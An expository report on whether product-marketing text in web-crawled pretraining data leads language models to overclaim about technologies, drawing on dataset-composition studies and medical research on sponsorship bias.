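# Marketing text in pretraining data and language models' overclaiming about technology

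## The question, and how a language model is trained

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly from text that automated programs have copied from the public web. Much of the web exists to sell things. Companies publish product pages, press releases and blogs and pay for sponsored articles, and many review sites earn a commission when a reader clicks through and buys. All of this is marketing text, meaning text whose publisher gains if the reader buys. The concern is that training on it leads models to overclaim, which means stating that a technology, such as an AI product, works better or more reliably than the best independent evidence supports. Researchers have studied parts of this problem, but no published experiment has tested the whole chain from training data to a model's answers.

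Suppose a teacher who is thinking of buying a program that detects AI-written text asks a chatbot how accurate it is. For one such program, the teacher could check the answer against a public record. Workado advertised its AI Content Detector as 98 percent accurate. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a proposed settlement over the claim, citing independent tests that found the detector 53 percent accurate on general-purpose content. The FTC's formal notice of the case, *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), describes the 53 percent more narrowly, as the underlying model's accuracy on non-academic AI-generated text. The agency alleged that the model could classify only academic writing well, while Workado's customers were submitting marketing copy. The news site CyberScoop reported that Workado did not formally acknowledge wrongdoing.

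A chatbot that repeated the advertised figure to the teacher would be wrong by 98 − 53 = 45 percentage points. This difference is the signed error, which is the model's estimate minus the independently measured value. It is positive when the model overclaims and negative when it underclaims.

Workado's detector is unusual because somebody outside the company tested it and the result became public. Independent evidence is often missing even for medical AI, where regulators want proof before a product goes on sale. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, found no peer-reviewed papers for 34 percent of 173 radiology products certified for the European market. Of the 421 papers that had appeared since an earlier count in 2020, only 45 percent were independent of the vendor. Manufacturers do submit clinical evidence to get certified, but the public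 can't see it. Antonissen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2026), in *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening*, found no public peer-reviewed evidence for 6 of 16 products. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found none for a fifth of eye-imaging products, and only a third of the studies were independent of the maker.

Among the 85 radiology products on the market at both counts, the share with at least one paper rose from 39 percent at the first to 81 percent at the second. The seller's own text therefore makes up the largest share of what is written about a product when it is new, which is also when people are most likely to ask about it.

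### From web page to training text

A web crawl is a bulk copy of web pages. A program called a crawler downloads a page, follows its links to other pages and repeats. Common Crawl, a nonprofit founded in 2007, publishes a new crawl for free about once a month. The November 2026 crawl holds 2.2 billion pages, according to Common Crawl's blog. The crawler can't fetch everything, so it prioritises sites near the centre of the web's network of links. A Mozilla Foundation study of 47 language models released between 2019 and 2023 found that at least 64 percent were trained on filtered Common Crawl data.

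Marketers have noticed this. In June 2026 the organisation published a free guide for consultants who help businesses get found online. *Introducing the AI Visibility Audit* (Burns, 2026) explains why the crawl matters to them: "If you are not in the crawl, you are not in the model."

Developers discard most of the crawled text before training. Most leading companies don't disclose how they do this, as Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2024) complained in *Data, Data Everywhere*. The Allen Institute for AI does, so its open model Olmo 3 is a good example. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, started with 252.6 billion crawled documents and cut them down as follows.

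| After this step | Crawled documents left |
|---|---|
| Text extraction | 252.6 billion |
| Rule-based filtering | 38.8 billion |
| Removing exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| Removing near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| Removing repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| Sampling the final training mix | 3.15 billion |

Extraction removes a page's code and keeps its readable text. In a similar pipeline, *CuraWeb* (2026), this step also removes headers, footers and "advertisement noise". That removes a banner next to a news story, but it leaves most of the sales copy on a product page, because that copy is the main text.

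The filtering rules then remove addresses on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, documents that are too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, stock spam phrases, and anything not in English. These rules catch the crudest advertising, but a tidy corporate website passes them easily.

Deduplication limits how often the same marketing text appears in training data. If two hundred sites reprint a press release word for word, exact matching reduces the copies to one document, and near-copy matching handles reprints that differ only in the header or footer. Rewritten versions survive, so a company's claim can still appear many times in different words. Burns (2025), in *From SEO to AIO*, a post since marked obsolete, advised businesses to syndicate their content so that it would survive preprocessing. With a pipeline like Olmo 3's, identical copies make the crawler more likely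 to find one of them, but they won't make the claim appear more often in the training data.

The remaining pages go through a quality filter, a classifier whose scores help decide which pages stay. The Olmo 3 team (Ettinger and colleagues) trained theirs to prefer text resembling chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations over a sample of ordinary web text. They sorted the pages into 24 topics and 20 quality tiers, dropped low-scoring pages and repeated the best ones up to seven times. Their topic-sorting tool came from *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) and can also sort pages by format, meaning their style, intent and venue, but they used it only for topics. A vendor's page about a detector and an independent test of the same detector would therefore fall under one topic, and only the quality score, which measures how closely a page resembles the preferred text,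 could separate them. No step in the procedure checks who profits from a page or whether its numbers are right.

Crawled web pages supplied 76.1 percent of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in Olmo 3's pretraining mix. Academic PDFs, code and mathematics made up nearly all the rest.

### What each stage of training does

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Over a passage of tokens x₁, x₂, … the quantity to minimise is

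L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

which is small when the model predicts the text well. Truth doesn't appear in the formula. Suppose ten passages give the accuracy of some detector, eight with the figure 98 and two with 53. If nothing else in the passages differed, the model would minimise its loss by giving 98 a probability of 0.8.

However, the 98 tends to follow phrases like "try it free", and the 53 tends to follow phrases like "the complaint alleges". A model can learn to predict each figure in its own context, but it is unclear which one it will give when a user asks a neutral question. Human readers often apply a source discount, giving less weight to a claim because of who makes it. The formula neither requires nor prevents this in a model.

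Olmo 3 was pretrained on about 5.9 trillion tokens. It then went through a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion more, heavy on mathematics, code and question answering, and then a stage with longer documents. The result is a base model, which continues text. Given a question about a detector's accuracy, it might well produce a plausible FAQ page.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue the next-token training on example conversations that show how an assistant should respond. Preference optimization uses pairs of answers to the same request, in which people or another model have judged one answer better, and pushes the model towards the better one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

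Olmo 3 went through all of these stages. Its reinforcement learning concentrated on tasks with answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and code, though the team extended it to general chat. A program can check a claim about a detector's accuracy only if someone has measured that accuracy and built the check, so training on checkable answers has no obvious way to correct an inflated product claim. Post-training took only about 9 of the 56 days spent training the first 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model.

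### Tone, claim and preference

People who worry about "marketing bias" in chatbots may mean different things. One is promotional tone, which is enthusiastic wording with or without a false claim, as in "This powerful, cutting-edge detector takes the guesswork out of grading." Another is an inflated factual claim, which can be worded neutrally, as in "The detector classifies 98 percent of texts correctly" when tests found 53 percent. A third is preference for a brand, or for a whole category such as AI, as in "Run the essays through an AI detector rather than asking a colleague to read them." That advice may be poor even if every fact given to support it is correct.

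Evidence for one of these is not evidence for another. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested deliberately commercial chatbots. Models instructed to persuade used superlatives and emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored products than for the alternatives, but fabrication rose by only 3 points. When the models had sponsored products to place but no instruction to persuade, the differences in wording nearly vanished. Because the promotional language came from the instructions, the experiment can't show what training data does, but it does show that a model's tone can become much more promotional with little increase in fabrication.

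Measurement adds to the confusion, because tone is by far the easiest thing to detect. *Hype or not?* (2025) describes classifiers built to judge whether an adjective in a sentence of biomedical writing is promotional. That judgment requires only the sentence, whereas finding out whether a claim is inflated requires knowing the true figure.

### The comparison with sponsored research

Medical researchers have spent decades studying sponsorship bias, a closely related problem in which studies paid for by a product's maker tend to favour the product more than other studies do. The motive is the same as in marketing text, and researchers can estimate the effect by comparing sponsored and independent studies of similar products. Medical AI now has a similar problem. Most of the literature in *Transforming Stroke Diagnosis with Artificial Intelligence*, a review of stroke software, was independent,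 but the most favourable performance claims for emerging uses often came from manufacturers. Independent head-to-head comparisons suggested that rival products performed about equally well.

Marketing text is only partly comparable to sponsored trials. A sponsored trial still has patients, a method and results that others can criticise, while a product page needs none of these. *Advertising of orthodontic appliances on websites in the UK* found evidence behind only 4 percent of the claims on the websites it examined. Marketing text therefore probably strays further from the facts than sponsored trials do, but it is also easier to recognise and discount. Medicine's figures can't simply be applied to language models, though its methods are more likely to carry over.

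### From sales copy to answer

For marketing text in the training data to make a model overclaim, five things have to hold.

1. Supply: sellers write a large part of the training text about a product. What counts is the marketing share of that product, the fraction of documents about it that are marketing text. Marketing could be a small part of the whole corpus and still be nearly everything available on a new scanner.
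2. Distortion: the sellers' text departs from independent findings, in the sellers' favour.
3. Learning: pretraining carries the distorted claims into the model, without enough of a source discount to cancel them.
4. Later training: post-training leaves the distortion in place, or adds to it.
5. Output: the distortion reaches the answers that people get to ordinary questions, where it appears as a positive signed error.

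If any link in the chain fails completely, the effect disappears. The direct test would be an ablation, which compares otherwise identical models trained with and without one ingredient, here marketing text. Without an ablation, a chatbot's optimistic answer is weak evidence for the chain, because it could have other causes.

If a product performs very well, a glowing answer about it is correct. A test for overclaiming therefore needs to compare the answer with an independent measurement of the product's performance, rather than only count compliments.

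The user's wording may also invite optimism. The question "How will this tool help my school?" presupposes that it will. Small changes in a request can have large effects. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) found that a thirty-token user prompt removed the tendency to recommend sponsored products in all twelve models tested. That tendency concerned preference rather than factual accuracy, but a study of overclaiming that used only one phrasing would still be hard to trust.

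The cause may instead be post-training. If the people or models that compare answers prefer confident ones, training will push the assistant towards confidence about every subject, including those where nobody is selling anything. If marketing text is the cause, overclaiming should be greater for products where marketing makes up more of the text about them, and the base model should already show some of it.

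## How much of the training text is written to sell

About a fifth of the text in a cleaned web crawl comes from types of pages that mostly exist to promote something, such as product pages and press releases. Quality filters remove much of this text before models are trained. Researchers found that these pages made up between 5 and 9 percent of the text left by two widely used filters. But those percentages are for text on all subjects. Marketing can make up a far larger share of the text about a single product, especially a new or obscure one.

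### Sorting the crawl by type of page

The most detailed count comes from WebOrganizer, the sorting tool that Wettig and colleagues built and the Olmo 3 team used for topics. WebOrganizer also assigns each page one of 24 formats. Wettig's team gave a large language model, Llama 3.1 405B, a short definition of each format, five worked examples, and the text and address of a page. The model picked the format that best matched the page's style, purpose and origin. Running it over a whole crawl would cost too much, so the team trained a far smaller model to imitate it, first on a million labels from a cheaper model and then on 80,000 from Llama 3.1 405B.

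The large model was fairly confident on 79 percent of the test pages. On those pages, the small model trained to imitate it gave the same answer 92 percent of the time, and about 80 percent of the time for the hardest format. Shuffling the order of the definitions and examples changed about 3 percent of the large model's own answers on the same pages.

Wettig and colleagues ran the small model on 200 billion tokens of Common Crawl text that had gone through rule-based filtering and deduplication but no quality filter. Most marketing text should fall under four of the 24 formats:

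- Product pages describe and promote a product or service.
- Organizational news covers press releases and blog posts by companies and other organizations.
- Spam and ads includes pages stuffed with keywords to attract search engines.
- Organizational "about" pages are where an organization describes itself. The definition warns that nobody has verified their content and that they may contain self-promotion.

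Together these formats made up 18.8 percent of the tokens, and product pages alone made up 11.5 percent.

That total includes some text that isn't marketing and misses some that is. The definitions cover universities, government agencies and charities, so a university's course description counts as a product page and a health department's press release counts as organizational news. But a lot of marketing text is classified under other formats. A "10 best AI detectors" article that earns a commission on every sale counts as a listicle, a how-to guide on a software company's blog may count as a tutorial, and a product catalogue counts as a "content listing". Adding all listicles, content listings, customer-support pages and FAQs would bring the total to 31.0 percent, which is surely too high, because content listings also include sitemaps, search results and pages of news headlines.

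### What quality filters leave

Wettig and colleagues also measured how two popular quality filters change the mix. FineWeb-Edu imitates a larger language model's ratings of how educational a page is. DCLM-fasttext, a cruder filter, uses words and pairs of words to score how closely a page resembles a reference collection, mostly conversations with GPT-4. With each filter, the researchers kept the highest-scoring pages, about 30 billion of the 200 billion tokens.

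| Format | Before quality filtering (% of tokens) | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product pages | 11.5 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| Organizational news | 3.4 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Spam and ads | 2.2 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Organizational "about" pages | 1.7 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Together | 18.8 | 8.6 | 5.1 |

Based on the totals, a token from these four marketing formats was 41 percent as likely as other tokens to pass the FineWeb-Edu filter and 23 percent as likely to pass the DCLM-fasttext filter.

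Neither filter specifically targets advertising. Sales copy probably scores badly because it seldom teaches anything and doesn't read like a helpful conversation. If so, marketing that does explain things should get through more easily, and the numbers fit that. FineWeb-Edu cut the share of product pages by almost two-thirds but the share of organizational news by only about a quarter. Listicles, a common format for affiliate reviews, made up 3.1 percent of the tokens before filtering, 2.8 percent after FineWeb-Edu and 3.1 percent after DCLM-fasttext.

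The DCLM-fasttext column is probably the better guide to Olmo 3, whose filter also favours text resembling chatbot conversations. If the four formats made up 5.1 percent of the roughly 4.5 trillion crawled tokens in the model's pretraining mix, they would account for about 230 billion tokens, more than the entire crawl sample that Wettig and colleagues labelled. This estimate is rough because the Olmo 3 team also rebalanced topics and repeated the best pages.

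Selecting pages by human approval has had a similar effect. Sharoff (2020), in *Know thy corpus! Robust methods for digital curation of Web corpora*, ran one genre classifier over several older collections. It classed 11 percent of ukWaC, a broad 2005 crawl of British websites, as promotional, compared with 2 percent of OpenWebText. OpenWebText follows the method used to collect training data for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and contains only pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted at least three times.

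At least one developer has deliberately reduced the advertising in its training data. The Chinese lab YuanLab.ai trained a classifier to sort web pages by subject and ran it on a sample of open crawl data. According to *Yuan3.0 Flash* (2026), the lab's report on its model of that name, most of the sample was advertising, lifestyle news, or entertainment and sports news. The lab reduced the share of advertising and of news it considered low-value, then discarded every text that scored below 0.6 on a quality scale from 0 to 1.

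### Sorting by purpose and by bias

Linguists sort texts by register, a type of text defined by its purpose and situation. *Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) uses the register labels that come with HPLT v2, a large web collection drawn from Common Crawl and the Internet Archive. The classifier that assigned them scores each page on every register and applies each label whose score passes a threshold, so a page can have several labels or none.

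The "informational persuasion" register, which covers advertisements and commercial sites, has about 421 billion tokens, or roughly 15 percent of the 2,849 billion across the nine main registers. That total counts pages with two labels twice and leaves out pages with no label, so 15 percent is only approximately the share of the corpus. One sub-register has more tokens than the register it belongs to. Reviews go under "opinion", even when the reviewer earns a commission.

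Myntti and colleagues used a version of HPLT v2 with near-copies removed but no further cleaning, so the fair comparison is with WebOrganizer's figure before quality filtering, 18.8 percent. The two classifiers use different definitions and training labels, but their totals are within a few percentage points of each other.

Both methods treat a page as belonging to a category or not. The small language models in *propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) instead rate commercial bias on a five-level scale. Commercial bias is one of 18 properties they label.

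| Level | What it means | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| None | No sign of commercial influence | Academic paper |
| Minimal | Mentions products but stays balanced | Even-handed product review |
| Moderate | Mixes information with promotion | Useful company blog |
| Heavy | Mainly promotes, with some information | Marketing article presented as information |
| Pure marketing | Only promotes | Sales page |

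The labelling instructions cover how a page reads: its tone, whether it mainly informs or sells, whether it mentions drawbacks and alternatives, and how hard it pushes the reader to act. They don't cover who profits from it. A useful company blog is rated only "moderate", although its publisher gains if the reader buys. Academic papers are the standard example of "none", so a clinical trial of a device would probably get that rating even if the manufacturer paid for it.

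Idahl and colleagues used the scale to label 10,000 documents from each of the five quality tiers in Nemotron-CC, Nvidia's dataset of Common Crawl pages. Pages in the higher tiers were better written and more informative on average, but the "high" tier still contained documents with heavy commercial bias and some that were pure marketing. This agrees with the WebOrganizer figures, in which filters greatly reduce marketing text but don't eliminate it.

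They also compared German, Spanish, French, Italian, Swedish and Finnish text in FineWeb-2, a dataset whose developers processed every language with the same steps. Commercial bias was one of the two properties that varied most between these languages. The researchers think the variation comes from differences in the web itself rather than from the processing. Percentages for mostly English text may therefore be a poor guide to what a model learns in Finnish.

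Idahl and colleagues tested the labels against the judgments of another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, rather than human judgments. Their best model scored 0.779 for overall agreement, where 1 would be perfect, but this test can't reveal any subtle promotion that both models miss.

### The share for one product

A chatbot's answer about one AI detector should depend mostly on the text about that detector, and the marketing share of that text can differ greatly from the share in the whole corpus. Suppose a training set has 100,000 pages about a famous phone, a fifth of them marketing, and 20 pages about an obscure detector, 19 of them marketing. Those 19 pages barely change the corpus-wide share, but they make up 95 percent of the pages about the detector.

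Shares this high are plausible for real products such as the radiology tools with no peer-reviewed papers, because the only other text about them is vendor material, news coverage and any user writing. A model whose training data ended in 2024 can't have learned about the accuracy of Workado's detector from the FTC's 2025 announcement.

Quality filters help much less with such products than with the crawl as a whole. Let m be a product's marketing share before filtering, and let r be the chance that a marketing page survives the filter divided by the chance that any other page does. After filtering, the marketing share is

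m′ = rm / (rm + 1 − m).

WebOrganizer's figures give r ≈ 0.41 for FineWeb-Edu and r ≈ 0.23 for DCLM-fasttext, if we count the four formats as marketing text and everything else as independent, and treat tokens as pages.

| Marketing share before filtering | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|
| 19% (the whole crawl) | 9% | 5% |
| 50% | 29% | 19% |
| 80% | 62% | 48% |
| 95% | 89% | 82% |
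| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Filtering out most of the marketing text in the crawl barely changes the balance between marketing and independent text about the obscure detector. If a product has no independent coverage, no other text can take the place of the marketing that was removed.

These numbers are illustrations, because they assume that pages about one product are filtered at the same rate as the average page, which won't always be true. User reviews fell from 1.9 percent of the crawl to 0.2 percent under FineWeb-Edu, an even steeper drop than that of product pages. If coverage of a kitchen gadget were half product pages and half user reviews, FineWeb-Edu would worsen the balance, leaving about three-quarters product pages. DCLM-fasttext keeps more of the user reviews, so product pages would make up a little over a quarter. For a medical device with published trials, both filters should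 help, because they raise the share of academic writing from 2.7 percent to 9.7 percent (FineWeb-Edu) and 4.9 percent (DCLM-fasttext).

Idahl and colleagues released more than three billion labels, each tied to a document in a public dataset, and 156 million of them cover the high-quality English part of Nemotron-CC. A researcher could find every document in that part that names a given real product and count how many are labeled as having heavy commercial bias. The researcher would still need to check who published the documents labeled "moderate".

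### What is changing the supply

A website can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away. A newspaper sells its articles and may not want an AI company to have them for free, while a company that sells scanners wants its product page copied as widely as possible. Blocking is therefore likely to remove more independent text than marketing text from training data, unless developers pay for licences to the blocked articles.

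Restrictions on crawlers affected web collections long before chatbots. Sharoff found a lot of text from schools, universities and government in ukWaC, and attributed this partly to their sites having fewer rules against crawlers.

Even heavy blocking by news sites would make little difference to the marketing share of the whole corpus. News articles are 9.0 percent of WebOrganizer's crawl, and if half of them disappeared, the share of the four marketing-heavy formats would rise from 18.8 to 19.7 percent. The marketing share of pages about a single product can change much more. If seven of the ten pages about a product come from sellers and three from newspapers, losing two of the newspaper pages raises the marketing share from 70 to 88 percent.

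The other big change is that language models now write much of the web. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. They used software to detect AI-written text and corrected for its errors using texts of known origin and pages from before 2022, when hardly any AI text existed. In August 2026, about 24 percent of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. That share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year in the two years before.

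The increase is concentrated where one would expect people to be selling things. The share was 29.5 percent on .com addresses, against 6.1 percent on .edu and 5.8 percent on .gov. When sites were grouped by how many connections they had to the rest of the web, the share was highest, at 27.5 percent, in the least connected group. Visokay and colleagues describe the little-connected part of the web as small businesses, local organizations and personal sites, such as a dog-walking service in Louisville and a French roofing contractor. This is only indirect evidence about marketing text, since newspapers use .com addresses too. The study also measured the crawl before any quality filter, so it can't show how much of this text ends up in training.

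AI writing matters here mainly because it makes claims easy to reword, and reworded versions of a claim can survive deduplication. A model that learned the claim from marketing text may have written some of those versions.

*SlopShape* (Madler, 2026) cites research that found AI assistance in up to 24 percent of corporate press releases. For an experiment on company blogs, Madler took 2,250 posts that people had written for 268 companies before ChatGPT existed, derived a brief from each, and had five AI models write a post from every brief, 11,250 in all. Madler then trained a classifier to distinguish the human posts from the AI ones by structure alone, meaning how a post presents its information, in what order and with what evidence. On companies it had not seen in training, the classifier scored 97.0 out of 100 on macro-F1, a standard measure of accuracy, and 96.1 after the AI models had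 reworded their posts. A developer could therefore probably remove AI-written company blog posts from training data, at least if they were unedited or only lightly disguised.

For the human-written posts, Madler chose companies that sell to other businesses and could plausibly win customers through search engines, and kept only posts that inform the reader. Such posts are marketing written as explanation. A filter for educational value is unlikely to reject them, and WebOrganizer's scheme may class some of them as tutorials or listicles.

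Changes to the crawler could instead reduce the amount of marketing text. Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, a study from the Common Crawl Foundation, found that roughly half of the variation in quality scores lies between websites rather than between pages of the same site, so a few pages are enough to roughly judge a whole site. In simulations, a crawler that sampled three pages per site and then downloaded more from the best-scoring sites collected up to 7.8 times as many high-quality pages per download as one that treated all sites alike. If Common Crawl adopted such a policy, the crawl would probably contain fewer product pages, since quality filters tend to score them low. Ostendorff defines quality as a classifier's estimate of how useful a page is for training, so a high score doesn't mean the page is accurate.

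### What developers don't disclose

All of these figures describe open datasets. For most commercial chatbots, outsiders can't find out what share of the training text came from product pages, whether the developer removed advertising, or how much weight it gave to company websites compared with journalism and research.

Openness about the data doesn't always help much either. Wettig and colleagues point out that FineWeb and DCLM, which contain trillions of tokens, were released with "no summary of their contents". They add that Meta's account of Llama 3 mentions only briefly that the company used a classifier to reduce over-represented kinds of web text. Ostendorff notes that published datasets also usually leave out the pages that filters rejected, so finding out what a filter removed means running it again on the raw crawl.

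Marketing text may therefore make up much less of the most widely used chatbots' training data than the 5 to 9 percent in WebOrganizer's filtered data, or it may make up more. A company could settle this for its own models without releasing any documents, by running a tool like WebOrganizer on its training mix and publishing the percentage of text in each of the 24 categories.

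## How a seller's money changes what gets reported

Marketing text can make a model overclaim only if the text describes products as better than independent tests find them to be. Medical research on sponsorship bias has measured a similar gap. Sponsored studies typically favour the sponsor's product a quarter to a third more often than other studies do, and differences in research quality don't explain this. Much of the gap comes from decisions about what to test, what to publish and how to describe the results, so a report can mislead without containing a false number. Vendors of AI products make the same decisions, and independent tests have sometimes found their products performing far below the advertised level.

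### Sponsored and independent studies

The standard reference is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), from Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence. It covers 75 papers that had each collected studies of drugs or medical devices, grouped them by who paid, and compared what they reported. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

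The reviewers expressed the gap as a risk ratio, which is the share of sponsored studies with a given outcome divided by the share of other studies with that outcome. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results show that the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
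| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

A ratio of 1.27 means that if half of the independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 percent of the sponsored studies would. The figure for harms is too uncertain to use. The last row suggests that sponsored studies are more likely to have conclusions that their results don't support. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

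The gap in conclusions was about the same for devices as for drugs, though only four papers made the comparison. The device result is relevant because regulators treat diagnostic AI as a medical device.

More recent trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues, 2023) examined the 600 most cited trials from those years. Companies alone paid for 303 of them, and 279 of those (92.1 percent) favoured the sponsor's product. Of the 106 trials that companies funded jointly with others, 85 (80.2 percent) did.

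The paper reports an odds ratio of 2.9, which matches the counts: (279/24) ÷ (85/21) = 2.9. Favourable conclusions were only 1.15 times as common in one group as in the other. The odds ratio is much higher because most trials in both groups were favourable. Both groups had company money, so neither was truly independent. Siena and colleagues say that their results don't necessarily prove bias.

Researchers have made similar comparisons for food. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) discusses an analysis of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. The odds of a favourable outcome were four to eight times higher when the drink's manufacturer had paid for the study. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* (Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero, 2016) compared 31 reviews of whether artificially sweetened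 drinks affect weight.

Two other comparisons are less clear-cut. Mugambi, Musekiwa and colleagues (2013), in *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes*, found no significant link between funding and overall conclusions in 67 trials of infant formula with added bacteria or fibre. The other comparison is of animal experiments on statins, a class of cholesterol drugs, and the surprising result is in its title: *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*.

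| Studies, and what counts as favourable | Industry-funded | Comparison group | Ratio of shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most-cited trials: conclusion favours the product (Siena and colleagues) | 279 of 303 (92%) | 85 of 106 (80%), partly industry-funded | 1.15 |
| Experiments on drinks: no unfavourable finding (Katan) | 16 of 16 (100%) | 12 of 19 (63%) | 1.6 |
| Reviews of sweetened drinks: favourable conclusion (Mandrioli and colleagues) | 4 of 4 (100%) | 15 of 23 (65%) | 1.5 |
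| Infant formula trials: positive conclusion (Mugambi and colleagues) | 32 of 40 (80%) | 7 of 11 (64%) | 1.26 |
| Animal studies of statins: favourable conclusion | 18 of 19 (95%) | 21 of 28 (75%) | 1.26 |

The infant formula result is weak evidence against sponsorship bias. Its ratio of 1.26 is close to Cochrane's, and only 11 trials had declared independent funding, so a gap of that size could easily miss significance. Another 16 trials had no stated funding source. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* (Akl and Khamis, 2019) cites a review of nutrition studies that found a similar ratio, 1.31, which narrowly missed significance.

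Company funding doesn't always inflate a study's measurements. In animal studies of statins, independent researchers measured larger benefits than company-funded researchers did, yet the company-funded papers drew favourable conclusions more often. The company-funded measurements may have been smaller because companies use animal experiments to decide whether to pay for expensive human trials, so they would lose money by overestimating a drug's benefits.

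Four of the 31 reviews of sweetened drinks received money from competitors, the sugar and water industries, and all four reached unfavourable conclusions, in line with their funders' interests. Text from sellers can therefore also lower a model's estimate of a product, if most of the training text about that product comes from its rivals.

Laboratory findings can differ just as sharply depending on who funds the research. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* (Fugh-Berman, 2013) describes research on whether a group of anaemia drugs that doctors gave to cancer patients might help tumours grow. In 32 of 34 studies by researchers without company funding, the drugs set off signals inside cells that could promote cancer. None of the ten researchers whom the manufacturers funded or employed reported such signals.

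### Whether sponsors simply back better products

A company has good reasons to pay for trials of products that it expects to succeed. It can also afford large, careful trials, which are better at detecting a real benefit. Sponsored studies could therefore be favourable simply because the products are good. Katan raises this objection about the research on drinks, arguing that a producer naturally chooses to study a product with a promising nutritional profile. Five of the unfavourable papers were about outbreaks of food poisoning, research that nobody would have asked the industry to fund.

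Sponsored studies look well made. The Cochrane review found that they did no worse on standard warning signs, such as poor randomisation, patients dropping out, and outcomes missing from the report, and that they more often kept patients and doctors from knowing who was getting which treatment. An earlier review, *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality*, found that sponsored studies had about four times the odds of favouring the sponsor, but none of the 13 papers that examined methods rated the sponsored studies as poorer. Adjusting for quality therefore does little to close the gap in favourable results, and might even widen it, since better blinding should make a trial less prone to errors that favour the treatment.

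These checks can't show whether the sponsored products were better to begin with. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) avoids this problem by comparing trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs but had different funders. In an example given by ScienceBlog, Wyeth, the maker of the antidepressant Effexor, was the only funder of 14 trials comparing it with Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. It did better in only one of three trials with other funding.

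The drugs were identical in both groups, so Effexor's quality can't explain the difference. Three trials are a small sample, but Oostrom found the same tendency across the dataset: a drug looked substantially more effective when its own manufacturer had paid for the trial. Observable features of the trials didn't explain this. An important cause was publication bias, which means that unfavourable results are less likely to be published.

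Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues (2023), in *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials*, found a much smaller effect. They combined research on 2,725 trials from 264 meta-analyses. A meta-analysis pools trials of much the same question, so comparing trials within it removes some of the advantage that sponsors gain by choosing favourable questions. For each comparison, they divided the odds ratio in commercially funded trials by the odds ratio in the others, so a figure below 1 meant the commercial trials reported larger benefits. The average was 0.95, with a confidence interval from 0.85 to 1.06, so there was no clear difference overall.

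The result changed when Nejstgaard and colleagues considered how much control the funder had. In research that assessed the risk of funder influence on a trial, the figure was 0.88 (0.79 to 0.97). If an independent trial found that a treatment cut the odds of a heart attack by 20 percent (an odds ratio of 0.80), a trial with a high risk of funder influence would on average report a cut of about 30 percent (0.80 × 0.88 ≈ 0.70). They say that this pattern needs confirmation.

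These studies suggest that sponsorship bias is real but that its size depends on what is compared. Cochrane counted favourable studies, which captures the sponsor's choice of question as well as any exaggeration in the answer. A model's signed error depends on the exaggeration, which may be modest when a sponsor pays for the research but doesn't interfere with it. The seller controls everything on a product page, so the closest medical comparison is the trials with a high risk of funder influence, though even those had to pass peer review.

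### How accurate numbers give a flattering picture

A sponsor can choose a weak treatment to compare its new product with. Akl and Khamis cite a 2006 overview of industry-funded trials, most of which compared the drug with a placebo, another drug from the same company or a different dose of the same drug. A favorable result from such a trial can be correct, but it doesn't show doctors whether the drug is better than what they already prescribe. A software company does something similar when it compares its new model only with its own previous one.

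The seller's choice of which outcome to report matters as much. At medical meetings in the early 2000s, Fugh-Berman watched speakers paid by Wyeth promote hormone treatment after menopause as a way to prevent dementia. They showed pictures of brain cells thriving with oestrogen and shrivelled and dying without it. But in a trial of 7,479 women over 65, the treatment raised the risk of dementia. The pictures could have been genuine, but they showed cells in a dish rather than the treatment's effect on memory, which was what the women wanted to know about.

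Companies can also leave failures unpublished. According to Fugh-Berman, an analysis of 546 registered drug trials found that 32 percent of those funded entirely by industry were published within two years of finishing, compared with 54 percent of government-funded trials.

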